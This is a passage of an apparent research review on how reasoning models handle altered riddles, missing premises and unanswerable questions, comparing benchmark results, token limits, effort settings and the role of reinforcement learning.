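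The slip rate also depends on the edit. Typing 15 chameleons instead of 13, or a boat limit of 300 kg instead of 100, takes one wrong digit. But the slip rate is practically zero for edits like describing rabbits as "permanently infertile" or adding a sentence stating that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models have still explained away both conditions, in the second case by calling the sentence a typo.

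In their Chinese benchmark, Yan and colleagues included only a few puzzles whose question has nothing to do with the conditions, because a reader could take these for misprints. One such puzzle gives the price of pears and asks for the price of apples.

### Telling the model that the text is correct

They also tested the defence directly, by putting a short instruction before each puzzle. It guaranteed that the problem was correct and asked the model to follow the literal meaning strictly. These are some of the results:

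| Model | Long reasoning | Originals (%) | Originals, with statement (%) | Altered (%) | Altered, with statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 86.1 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | no | 80.9 | 79.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | no | 81.9 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 77.3 | 72.4 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 80.0 | 79.2 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
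| Gemini 2.0 Flash | off | 73.7 | 61.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | on | 81.9 | 79.4 | 23.8 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 71.9 | 71.4 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 86.5 | 86.1 | 22.7 | 26.3 |

If most errors came from correcting supposed misprints, this statement should have removed most of them. It closed about a fifth of o1's gap between the original and altered puzzles, and about a seventeenth of R1's. These gains may still overstate the role of misprints, because an instruction to read literally could also make a model less likely to miss a condition.

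The statement made less difference to models with long reasoning. On the altered puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nine points with thinking off and four with it on. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained six with thinking off and three with it on. DeepSeek-V3 gained nine, while the reasoning model R1 gained four. The versions without long reasoning also lost more on the originals, so they may have followed the instruction more closely. With the statement in the prompt, none of the three reasoning versions scored higher on the altered puzzles than its counterpart.

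The largest side effect was on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose accuracy on the originals nearly halved. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of "fairness" and didn't give a definite answer. Ordinary questions need a somewhat charitable reading, and an instruction to be literal can make models read them too strictly. But this side effect isn't inevitable, since o1 gained 11 points on the altered puzzles and lost nothing on the originals.

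Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the misprint defence. Yan and colleagues gave the models the original puzzle and its solution as an example, then the altered puzzle, with the same statement that the text was correct. Someone who has just typed the original correctly is unlikely to mistype it the second time. o1 scored 49.4% and R1 only 29.0%. The defence may explain some of o1's errors but explains very few of R1's.

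### A habit that is right on average

Fascendini and colleagues consider a broader version of the defence, that looking for a trick in anything that looks like a riddle is statistically rational if nearly all such texts have trick answers. They reply that their conclusion is the same whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference from surface features, because in both cases the model has not checked whether this particular problem needs a trick.

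The reply works against a model that responds only to how a riddle looks. It doesn't answer the misprint defence, because a reader who repairs a misprint has checked the content, noticed that it differs from the original and judged the difference a mistake. Both kinds of model give the same answer, but only one that repairs misprints has a reason to mention the change. o1 didn't mention the added sentence about Linda, which counts against the misprint defence in that case, at least judging by its visible answer.

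The human results in the same study don't settle the matter either. People did much better than most of the models on the altered riddles, but Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a misprint. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well.

The familiar answer also still works for some altered riddles. In one original, a prisoner will be hanged if he tells a lie and beheaded if he tells the truth. The classic solution is to say "You will hang me", because hanging him would make the statement true and beheading him would make it false. In the altered version, he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement will save him. But the classic reply still works, because neither hanging him nor freeing him would be consistent with the rule. In another original,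 two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, which is enough for four people but also for three.

Accepting such alternative answers raised people's accuracy only from 77.4% to 80.5% on the altered riddles, but from 36.7% to 50.5% on the originals.

### Answering as written and mentioning the misprint

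A good response can address both readings. For the cars, it could say that they never meet because they are driving apart, and add that if the user meant them to drive towards each other, they would meet after about two hours and 18 minutes. This takes one extra sentence and helps all 30 people in the invented example. If the model instead corrects the question without saying so, it helps only the 20 who made a mistake and gives the other ten a wrong answer.

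The literal answer should usually come first, because the user can check it against the text. Mentioning the possible misprint matters more than the order, though, and a reader who is nearly certain of a misprint could reasonably mention it first.

Most tests give little credit for such a response. Fascendini and colleagues asked for "one definitive answer", which discouraged a model from offering two. Yan and colleagues' automatic marker marked answers only right or wrong, so whether a double answer was marked right depended on how the marker read it. A model might therefore handle altered puzzles better in conversation than on a benchmark, but only if it notices the change.

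### Presuming that an answer exists

A model that repairs a misprint presumes that the user meant to ask a different question. Models also tend to presume that a question has an answer, which is usually true of textbook problems. The 32 unsolvable puzzles in the Chinese benchmark test this presumption. In one, the solver must find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance, and in another, the solver must say which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day.

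Yan and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model that the text was correct, showing it another unsolvable problem with its answer, and doing both.

| Model | Long reasoning | No help (%) | Statement (%) | Example (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 13.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | no | 13.1 | 30.6 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 10.6 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 36.3 |
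| o3-mini | yes | 6.3 | 10.6 | 23.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | no | 5.6 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 3.1 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |

With five attempts per puzzle, R1 gave an acceptable answer in about five of 160 attempts, and in only about 18 with both remedies. The models without long reasoning initially scored no higher than o1, but GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o overtook o1 when given both remedies.

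The statement helped, although its first half could have hurt, since guaranteeing that a problem is correct might suggest that it has a solution. Most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to read literally. The gain from the example is less impressive, because having just seen an unsolvable problem may make a model more likely to call any problem unsolvable.

### Suspecting a gap and answering anyway

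A puzzle can also lack an answer because a necessary fact is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define this case precisely. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. A complete problem has exactly one such answer. If removing one premise leaves any other number of answers, the result is a missing-premise problem:

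|F(P, Q)| = 1, but |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

Here P′ is P with the premise removed. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he covers 540 metres a week. If the problem omits the length of a sprint, his total can't be determined.

Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 grade-school problems and checked by hand that the results were unsolvable. GPT-4o then judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

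| Model | Long reasoning | Declined or asked (%) | Average tokens, incomplete problem | Average tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| Gemini 1.5 | no | 54.5 | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | no | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 44.0 | 219 | 246 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 24.6 | 2,302 | 519 |
| o3-mini | yes | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |

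The paper concludes that models without long reasoning handle missing premises much better. That is true of most of the models, but o1 had the best score in the table. The closest comparison is between the two Qwen models. The one with extra training on R1's output declined about half as often as the other and wrote about ten times as much. On 58 harder competition problems with a premise removed, o1 declined 30.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o and 3.8% for R1.

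R1 often seemed to detect the gap. Fan and colleagues split its traces into paragraphs and had GPT-4o check each paragraph for doubt about whether the problem was solvable. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of traces, first occurring at about the second paragraph on average. R1 declined to answer in only 16.5% of cases, so it must have expressed doubt and answered anyway in at least 79%.

In between, the models repeatedly returned to the question and guessed at what the user had intended. R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response to an incomplete problem, compared with about four times for a complete one. When the entire question was "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. A model that assumes an answer exists will look for a version of the question that has one, which leads it to presume a misprint.

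However, the 95.5% figure may overstate how often R1 had identified the gap, since a passing doubt is weaker than a conclusion. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model recognises in its trace that information is missing and, separately, how often it declines to give a final answer. The models they tested declined to answer 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions, although they were highly accurate on complete ones.

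Gu and colleagues then trained two open-weight models on questions with missing premises. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases and declined to answer in 63.6%. If it declined only after recognising the gap, it missed the gap in 22% of cases and recognised it but answered anyway in another 14%. The corresponding figures for a smaller model distilled from R1 were 35% and 12%, so missing the gap was the more common failure for both models after this training. When Gu and colleagues instead trained models to write whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models declined nearly every time they recognised a gap.

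*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but don't decline to answer when it isn't. Together with the traces, this makes it hard to attribute the failures simply to models not detecting the gap.

### Wider tests of unanswerable questions

The same behaviour appears outside mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, with the dog's weight left out. The main measure is the share of such questions on which a model avoids a definite answer.

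Two reasoning models were compared with the models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning versions were on average 24% worse at declining to answer, and were worse even on mathematics and science questions. Their traces contained more expressions of uncertainty, but their final answers were still definite. A system prompt that described when to decline helped both kinds of model.

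This comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models, a Llama model distilled from R1 and s1.1, learned from written examples of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer. In Fan and colleagues' tests, s1.1 averaged about 5,000 tokens on incomplete grade-school problems, so the limit may have interrupted many traces before they reached a conclusion.

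A length limit matters even more in DNR Bench, short for "Don't Reason Bench", a set of 150 prompts that should need only a brief reply. Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report in *DNR Bench* that GPT-4o handled 42% of the 50 unanswerable questions correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled handled 12%, and DeepSeek-R1 handled none. But these scores are for a limit of 1,000 tokens. R1 needed about three times as many for an incomplete school problem, so it may have scored zero only because it hadn't finished.

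Scores rose to 98% for GPT-4o, 82% for Claude and 20% for R1 when the models were told to point out unanswerable or incorrect questions. With these instructions and no length limit, R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across the benchmark. The reasoning models could therefore often recognise a bad question, but they had to be told to look for one and given enough room to finish.

The instructions also lowered some scores, as the literal-reading statement did for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Some prompts describe a friend's difficult research problem and end by asking how the model is doing. GPT-4o's score on these prompts fell from 84% to 8%, and Claude's from 80% to 4%. The instructions told the models to point out when a prompt asked no question, and the models stopped answering the friendly question at the end.

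One of the mathematics prompts shows how a model can notice a contradiction without acting on it. A recipe uses 200 ml of milk, and 60% of it goes into the batter. The rest is split equally between frosting and glaze, but the frosting uses 70 ml. An equal split of the remaining 80 ml would give the frosting 40 ml. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 quickly noticed the conflict, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. With the instructions, it gave a correct answer within 2,760 tokens.

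DNR Bench accepts a response that points out the contradiction. *FlowEdit* (2026) proposes a more helpful standard, on the grounds that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers, one for each consistent subset of the conditions. The glaze gets 40 ml if we drop the 70 ml condition, 10 ml if we drop the equal split, and 70 ml if we drop the 60%. A response that named the conflict and listed these answers would let the user choose the one they meant.

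The benchmark is stricter on questions with missing information. Under the marking instructions in an earlier version, by Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025), any response that makes an assumption fails. A reply that asked for the dog's weight but worked out the dose for a 20-kg dog as an illustration could fail under that rule, although AbstentionBench would probably count it as declining to give a definite answer. Some of the replies marked as failures on such tests can therefore be useful.

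### Results from 2026

Newer models still often miss flaws in difficult problems. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new mathematics problems from mathematicians and students, and kept 99 submissions that reviewers had rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer. These flaws are presumably honest mistakes, unlike those in most unanswerable test questions. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw.

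With reasoning enabled for every model, GLM-5 scored 49.5%, GPT-5 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. Mathematical ability doesn't explain these differences, since GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B solved similar shares of the benchmark's hardest valid problems, 9.6% and 8.0%. The models were also inconsistent. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts for 73.7% of the problems, so a single answer doesn't reliably show what it can detect.

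Some models have become considerably better at challenging obvious nonsense. BullshitBench tests whether a model challenges a question that makes no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every vendor's models accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, whereas later Claude models pushed back more than 70% of the time. Arena, a platform for comparing models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series far outperformed all others on the benchmark's second version, which has 100 questions. Extended reasoning made the results worse for most model families outside Anthropic.

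Skill at rejecting nonsense doesn't seem to carry over to altered puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to one of the series that did best on BullshitBench, but with thinking mode off it came last of nine models on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles. The two tests call for different responses, because a model should challenge the false premise of a nonsense question but accept the valid premise of most altered riddles as written.

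## Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning could either help or hurt on altered puzzles. A model that writes more has more chances to reread the puzzle and catch a condition it missed. Most models recovered in a similar way when von Recum and colleagues inserted errors into their reasoning traces. But a longer trace also gives the model more chances to reason back to the familiar answer. The model that changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to "temporarily infertile" ones had already read the phrase, and would have answered correctly if it had accepted the phrase as written and stopped there.

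Turning thinking mode on and off is a rough test, because the switch can change the prompt's format as well as the length of the trace. Researchers have also varied the length in three other ways:

- They ask for more or less reasoning, in the prompt or through an effort setting. Models may comply only loosely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024.
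- They cut the trace off after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. This controls the length better but may interrupt a calculation.
- They let the model decide, collect several answers to each question, and compare the short ones with the long ones. This interferes least, but a trace may be long because the model was already in trouble.

### Counting questions dressed as famous paradoxes

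Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for simple tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and is given a friend's riddle in which there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. It is then asked how many fruits it has, and the answer is always two. Each of the 2,500 questions of this type contains one to five irrelevant statements. Another set uses Python snippets as the distraction.

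To vary the length of reasoning, they gave Claude and the open-weight models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and they ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. Separately, they collected five answers to every question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question appears once at each rank, so the long answers don't come disproportionately from hard questions.

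| Distraction | Model | How length varied | Accuracy, short reasoning | Accuracy, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Claude Opus 4 | on request, and by rank | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Numbers, five statements | DeepSeek-R1 | by rank | 70% | 30% |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4 | on request | nearly 100% | about 80% |

OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% on the questions with numbers. It also wrote less than the other two models, which may explain some of its stability.

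R1's steep drop in accuracy appeared only in the ranked answers, with no clear trend when the prompt asked for more reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites a possible explanation from earlier work: short answers come from traces that start on the right path, while long ones come from traces that start badly and struggle to recover, so length would be a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

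Logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with attributes such as foods and hobbies, gave a similar result. All nine models did worse in their longer answers, yet asking for more reasoning raised the accuracy of several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Gema and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. The results fit that explanation too, because ranking answers by length can't distinguish between the two explanations.

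The evidence of harm is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on the fruit questions fell under both methods. It fell even when the prompt said that the model didn't need to use the whole token budget. This matters because an order to use thousands of tokens to count two fruits might push any model towards the irrelevant material.

A model can answer the fruit questions by ignoring an odd detail, but it has to use the odd detail in an altered puzzle. A set of 812 counting questions worded like famous paradoxes is closer to the altered puzzles. In the birthday paradox, a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance of including two with the same birthday. The trivial version says that a room of n people has this chance of a shared birthday and asks how many rooms there are, so the answer is one. Google DeepMind had used such a question on a recruitment page to screen out the use of language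 models.

Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions as their reasoning got longer, under both methods. Responses typically began by noting that the question resembled a known paradox and then attempted the paradox's complicated solution. o3's accuracy stayed fairly level across its own short and long answers. The paper's appendix says OpenAI's models improved with length, though from a lower starting point. The paper shows these accuracies only in plots.

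Adding irrelevant statements to the paradoxes tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, although similar additions had made the fruit questions harder. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the extra text disguising the paradox, so that o3 answers the actual question instead of applying a remembered solution. OpenAI hides o3's traces, so this explanation is based on the pattern of scores. Seven pointless statements may instead make the question look more obviously like a trick. In either case, o3's difficulty depends on how the question looks, and longer reasoning doesn't seem to make it worse.

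With extended reasoning, the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one whose problems contain irrelevant sentences, so these declines are not typical of easy questions.

Distraction remains a problem for newer models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking by length on four benchmarks. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. Without that material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. This test has the same weakness as the original ranking, since the misleading material may have caused both the errors and the extra length.

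Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of questions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Questions with more numbers were harder. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong reasoning model had failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fall for these traps in ordinary use. They are evidence that irrelevant numbers still mislead newer models, but not that longer reasoning causes the errors.

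### Token limits on altered problems

Jang and colleagues tested the effect of shorter reasoning on altered mathematics problems. When Qwen3-32B's trace reached a set number of tokens, they added a sentence saying that time was limited and the model had to answer now. They then closed the trace and let the model write its solution. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Limit (tokens) | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Original MATH-500 |
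|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| 10,000 | 36.0 | 57.4 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| 4,000 | – | – | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| 2,000 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

On both sets, each tighter limit raised accuracy on the altered problems and lowered it on the originals. Each altered score has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so only the 22-point gain on the AIME at 2,000 tokens is large enough to be convincing on its own. With thinking mode off, Qwen scored 43.4% on the altered AIME problems and 47.1% on the altered MATH ones, so the tightest limit brought it back to roughly the accuracy it could reach without long reasoning.

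A fixed short limit is not a practical remedy, because its cost on ordinary problems is too high. At 2,000 tokens, Qwen gained 21.9 points on the altered AIME problems and lost 44.1 on the originals. For a mixture of the two, the limit pays off only if the share of altered problems is greater than

44.1 / (21.9 + 44.1) ≈ 0.67

On the MATH problems, the share of altered problems would have to exceed 61% for a general limit on reasoning to help. Few users send a model mostly altered competition problems, and a system that could detect the altered ones wouldn't need a general limit.

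Faulty answer keys may also account for part of the gain. In all three printed problems with a wrong key, the keyed answer is one a hasty solver might reach, so a model that works more carefully loses marks. If such keys are common in the dataset, they could make short reasoning look better than it is.

On the altered AIME problems, Qwen's reasoning after the first 2,000 tokens appears to have done more harm than good, but the scores don't show that length itself caused the errors. The altered problems may need less work, in which case Qwen would often have the right answer early, and further reasoning could only confirm it or lose it. On a hard original, Qwen may need the extra tokens to finish. The scores at 2,000 tokens fit this explanation, since Qwen solved about half of the altered AIME problems within that limit but little more than a quarter of the originals.

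*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) likewise found that models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest versions of four planning puzzles. Its better-known finding, that reasoning models collapse on the hardest versions, is less secure. In the river-crossing puzzle, a three-person boat can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, and in the Tower of Hanoi, the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs wouldn't fit within the 64,000-token limit.

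The content of the traces is more direct evidence of drift. Jang and colleagues found that failed traces increasingly resembled the original solution as they went on. This suggests that the model was filling the extra text with the known solution. If the altered problems were merely short, the extra text could be about anything, such as repeated checks of a correct answer. If the model is drifting toward the known solution, length matters because it gives the model room to drift, and the same number of tokens spent rereading the conditions might do no harm.

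Testing a context-shifted version of each problem could distinguish between these explanations. If a token limit helped just as much on the context-shifted version, the cause would be too much reasoning on an easy problem. If it helped only on the version that resembles the original, drift towards the known solution would be the better explanation.

Extra reasoning can also turn right answers to ordinary questions into wrong ones. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) gave four models increasing token budgets and found that a larger budget generally helped. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3 8B went from right to wrong at least once on 25.8% of the questions as the budget grew. These switches were concentrated at budgets of 1,024 tokens or more, and some may be due to chance.

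### Effort settings in newer models

There is little evidence on how effort settings affect the performance of 2026 models on altered puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues didn't compare settings in their riddle study, and Kelly and colleagues don't report separate scores for altered riddles. Kelly and colleagues do report that extra reasoning helps far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 29 points across both kinds of task, so its gain on text alone was probably larger. Since most people find these questions easy, the gain counts against the idea that long reasoning generally makes models worse at easy questions.

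Several other tests compare effort settings, but they use images. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) uses mazes, *CaveBench* (2026) uses questions about the physics of pictured scenes, and *VRIQ* (2026) uses visual puzzles like those in IQ tests.

| Task | Model | Effort settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GPT-5.4 | none, low, medium | 12, 85, 91 solved |
| Mazes | GPT-5.5 | none, low, medium | 15, 92, 96 solved |
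| Mazes | Claude Sonnet | none, low | 6, 2 solved |
| Physical scenes | Sol (OpenAI) | low, high | 59.5%, 74.0% |
| Physical scenes | Gemini | low, high | 15.5%, 8.0% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, high | 67.3%, 70.9% |
| Natural visual puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, high | 66.1%, 67.0% |

On the mazes, nearly all of the OpenAI models' improvement came from going from no reasoning to a little. The effect of further effort varied by model and type of question. In *CaveBench*, higher effort raised Sol's score from four to ten out of ten on scenes with pendulums, but lowered it from seven to five on scenes with materials under load. With so few questions per scene, the drop could easily be chance. None of these tests has a familiar answer that conflicts with the text, so improvement with more effort doesn't mean that a model would also do better on altered puzzles.

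A model's size may also affect whether reasoning helps. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions in a reference text. Thinking mode made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this and helped only larger models. But on the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, thinking mode hurt Qwen3-235B almost as much as the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

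According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), however, thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. In conversation, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but it is literally true even if everyone left. Thinking may have the opposite effect here from the one it had on the infertile rabbits because a sentence about guests has no famous solution to draw the model away from its literal meaning.

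## What reinforcement learning contributes

Reasoning models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning, and the same training may teach some of them to explain away an odd condition in a puzzle. The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, so this habit would be a side effect of how training uses rewards to update the model.

### From reward to habit

DeepSeek's method, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, has the model make several attempts at one question and scores each attempt against the others:

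advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Every part of an attempt is assigned the same advantage, so a stray remark in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model keep the changes gradual.

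Here is an invented case. A training problem should have two cars driving towards each other, but a misprint has them driving apart, and the answer key still gives 300/130 hours. The model makes eight attempts. Six treat the text as a mistake, repair it and earn 1. Two read it literally, answer that the cars never meet, and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433, which gives these advantages:

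- repairing the text: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58
- reading it literally: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

The update makes repairs more likely, along with any sentence in them that calls the condition a typo, and makes literal readings less likely. If only one attempt in eight had repaired the text, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces a rare repair that is rewarded. If all eight had repaired it, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

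This is only a hypothesis about how a model could learn to repair text. The misprints could be accidental, but the real training sets would have to contain enough of them. Training can also discourage repairs. When a correctly printed problem has an unusual condition, attempts that "repair" the condition reach the wrong answer and receive a negative advantage. The habit would grow only if repairs led to right answers more often than wrong ones. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, with a few hundred misprints added to one copy's set, and comparing the copies on altered puzzles.

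Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before training, the model succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to use the required format and to produce more reliably the answers it could already find. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, with accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps. If the same applies to how a model reads a puzzle, then before reinforcement learning it may take "permanently infertile" literally in some attempts and reinterpret it in others, and the rewards then determine which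 response becomes usual.

### What comparisons of finished models leave open

Most of the evidence against reinforcement learning comes from comparing a reasoning model with a related model that lacks long reasoning. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often did worse on altered puzzles, but they acknowledge that they did not identify which part of the training caused this.

DeepSeek-R1 shows why this is difficult. Its developers first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained it on written examples again, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning used models of human preferences to score responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any of these stages could change how R1 treats an odd condition. A reward for helpfulness, for instance, might favour answering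 the question the user probably meant.

R1-Zero would allow a cleaner test of what reinforcement learning contributes, because DeepSeek applied it directly to the base model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But Yan et al. and Jang et al. both compared R1 with V3, so their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Jang and colleagues also tested several models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards. On the altered AIME problems, all scored below the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which got 51.5%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with a simple reward for correct answers, got 43.0% on those problems and 40.5% on the altered MATH-500 problems, where the instruction-tuned model got 38.0%. Neither difference is much larger than the margins of error of about six to eight points. Absolute Zero Reasoner, which generated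 its own training tasks and checked them by running code, scored clearly lower than the instruction-tuned model on both sets, at 33.5% and 22.6%.

The pattern reversed among models with 1.5 billion parameters: two reasoning models scored 33.8% and 37.5% on the altered AIME problems, compared with 24.6% for Qwen. The faulty answer keys in this dataset make all these figures unreliable, but the figures do not support the idea that reinforcement learning has one fixed effect on altered problems.

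### Training on one rule and testing on another

In a controlled experiment, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model in different ways and then changed the task. The experiment, reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13.

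For example, suppose the cards are a queen, a 7, a 6 and an ace. Under the training rule the queen counts as 10, so 10 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 24. Under the new rule it counts as 12, so the same sum comes to 26 and the right answer is 12 + 7 + 6 − 1. A model that ignores the stated rule will give the familiar answer, much as it might on an altered puzzle.

The second task was to navigate a city by following directions. The model learned to move using compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Every copy of the model began with some supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. One copy then received more supervised fine-tuning and another received reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computing. The table gives accuracy under the new rule. For navigation,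 accuracy is the share of individual steps that were right.

| Task | At the start (%) | After more fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under rules the model had not trained on, which counts against the view that it always makes a model default to the familiar version of a task. But the gains on the card game were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the hands. Most of the gap between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning comes from the accuracy lost with further fine-tuning.

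A program also checked each of the model's answers and reported the result so the model could try again, which a chatbot user wouldn't do. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the text card game by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one. When Chu and colleagues started from a copy of the model that had been fine-tuned too much, it kept applying the training rule even after reinforcement learning. Something similar might happen with a famous puzzle that a model has read thousands of times, although the experiment didn't include one.

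Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training examples, not the method, caused the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Qwen2.5-7B learned Sokoban from examples that used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It then solved 98% of puzzles with those commands and none when the prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or symbols.

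To find out why, they kept the new commands in the prompt but scored the model as if the old ones still applied. It succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still play the game but had ignored the instruction, which had never varied in training, so the model had never needed to use it.

When each training example instead used four random words as commands, the model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with commands it had never seen, but none under the old scoring. Adding written reasoning to the varied examples raised this to between 97% and 100%. Reinforcement learning without varied commands reached 55% to 76%.

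The reasoning examples came from another model that had learned these tasks by reinforcement learning, so the best result can't be credited to imitation alone. But the answers without reasoning came from a search program, and varying the commands was enough to make training on those work too. Variety without reasoning was not enough in the card game. When the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, Qwen scored 7% with variety alone, 89% with variety and reasoning examples, and 80% after reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its average on these same tests, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

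*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap between RL and SFT in models that process images.

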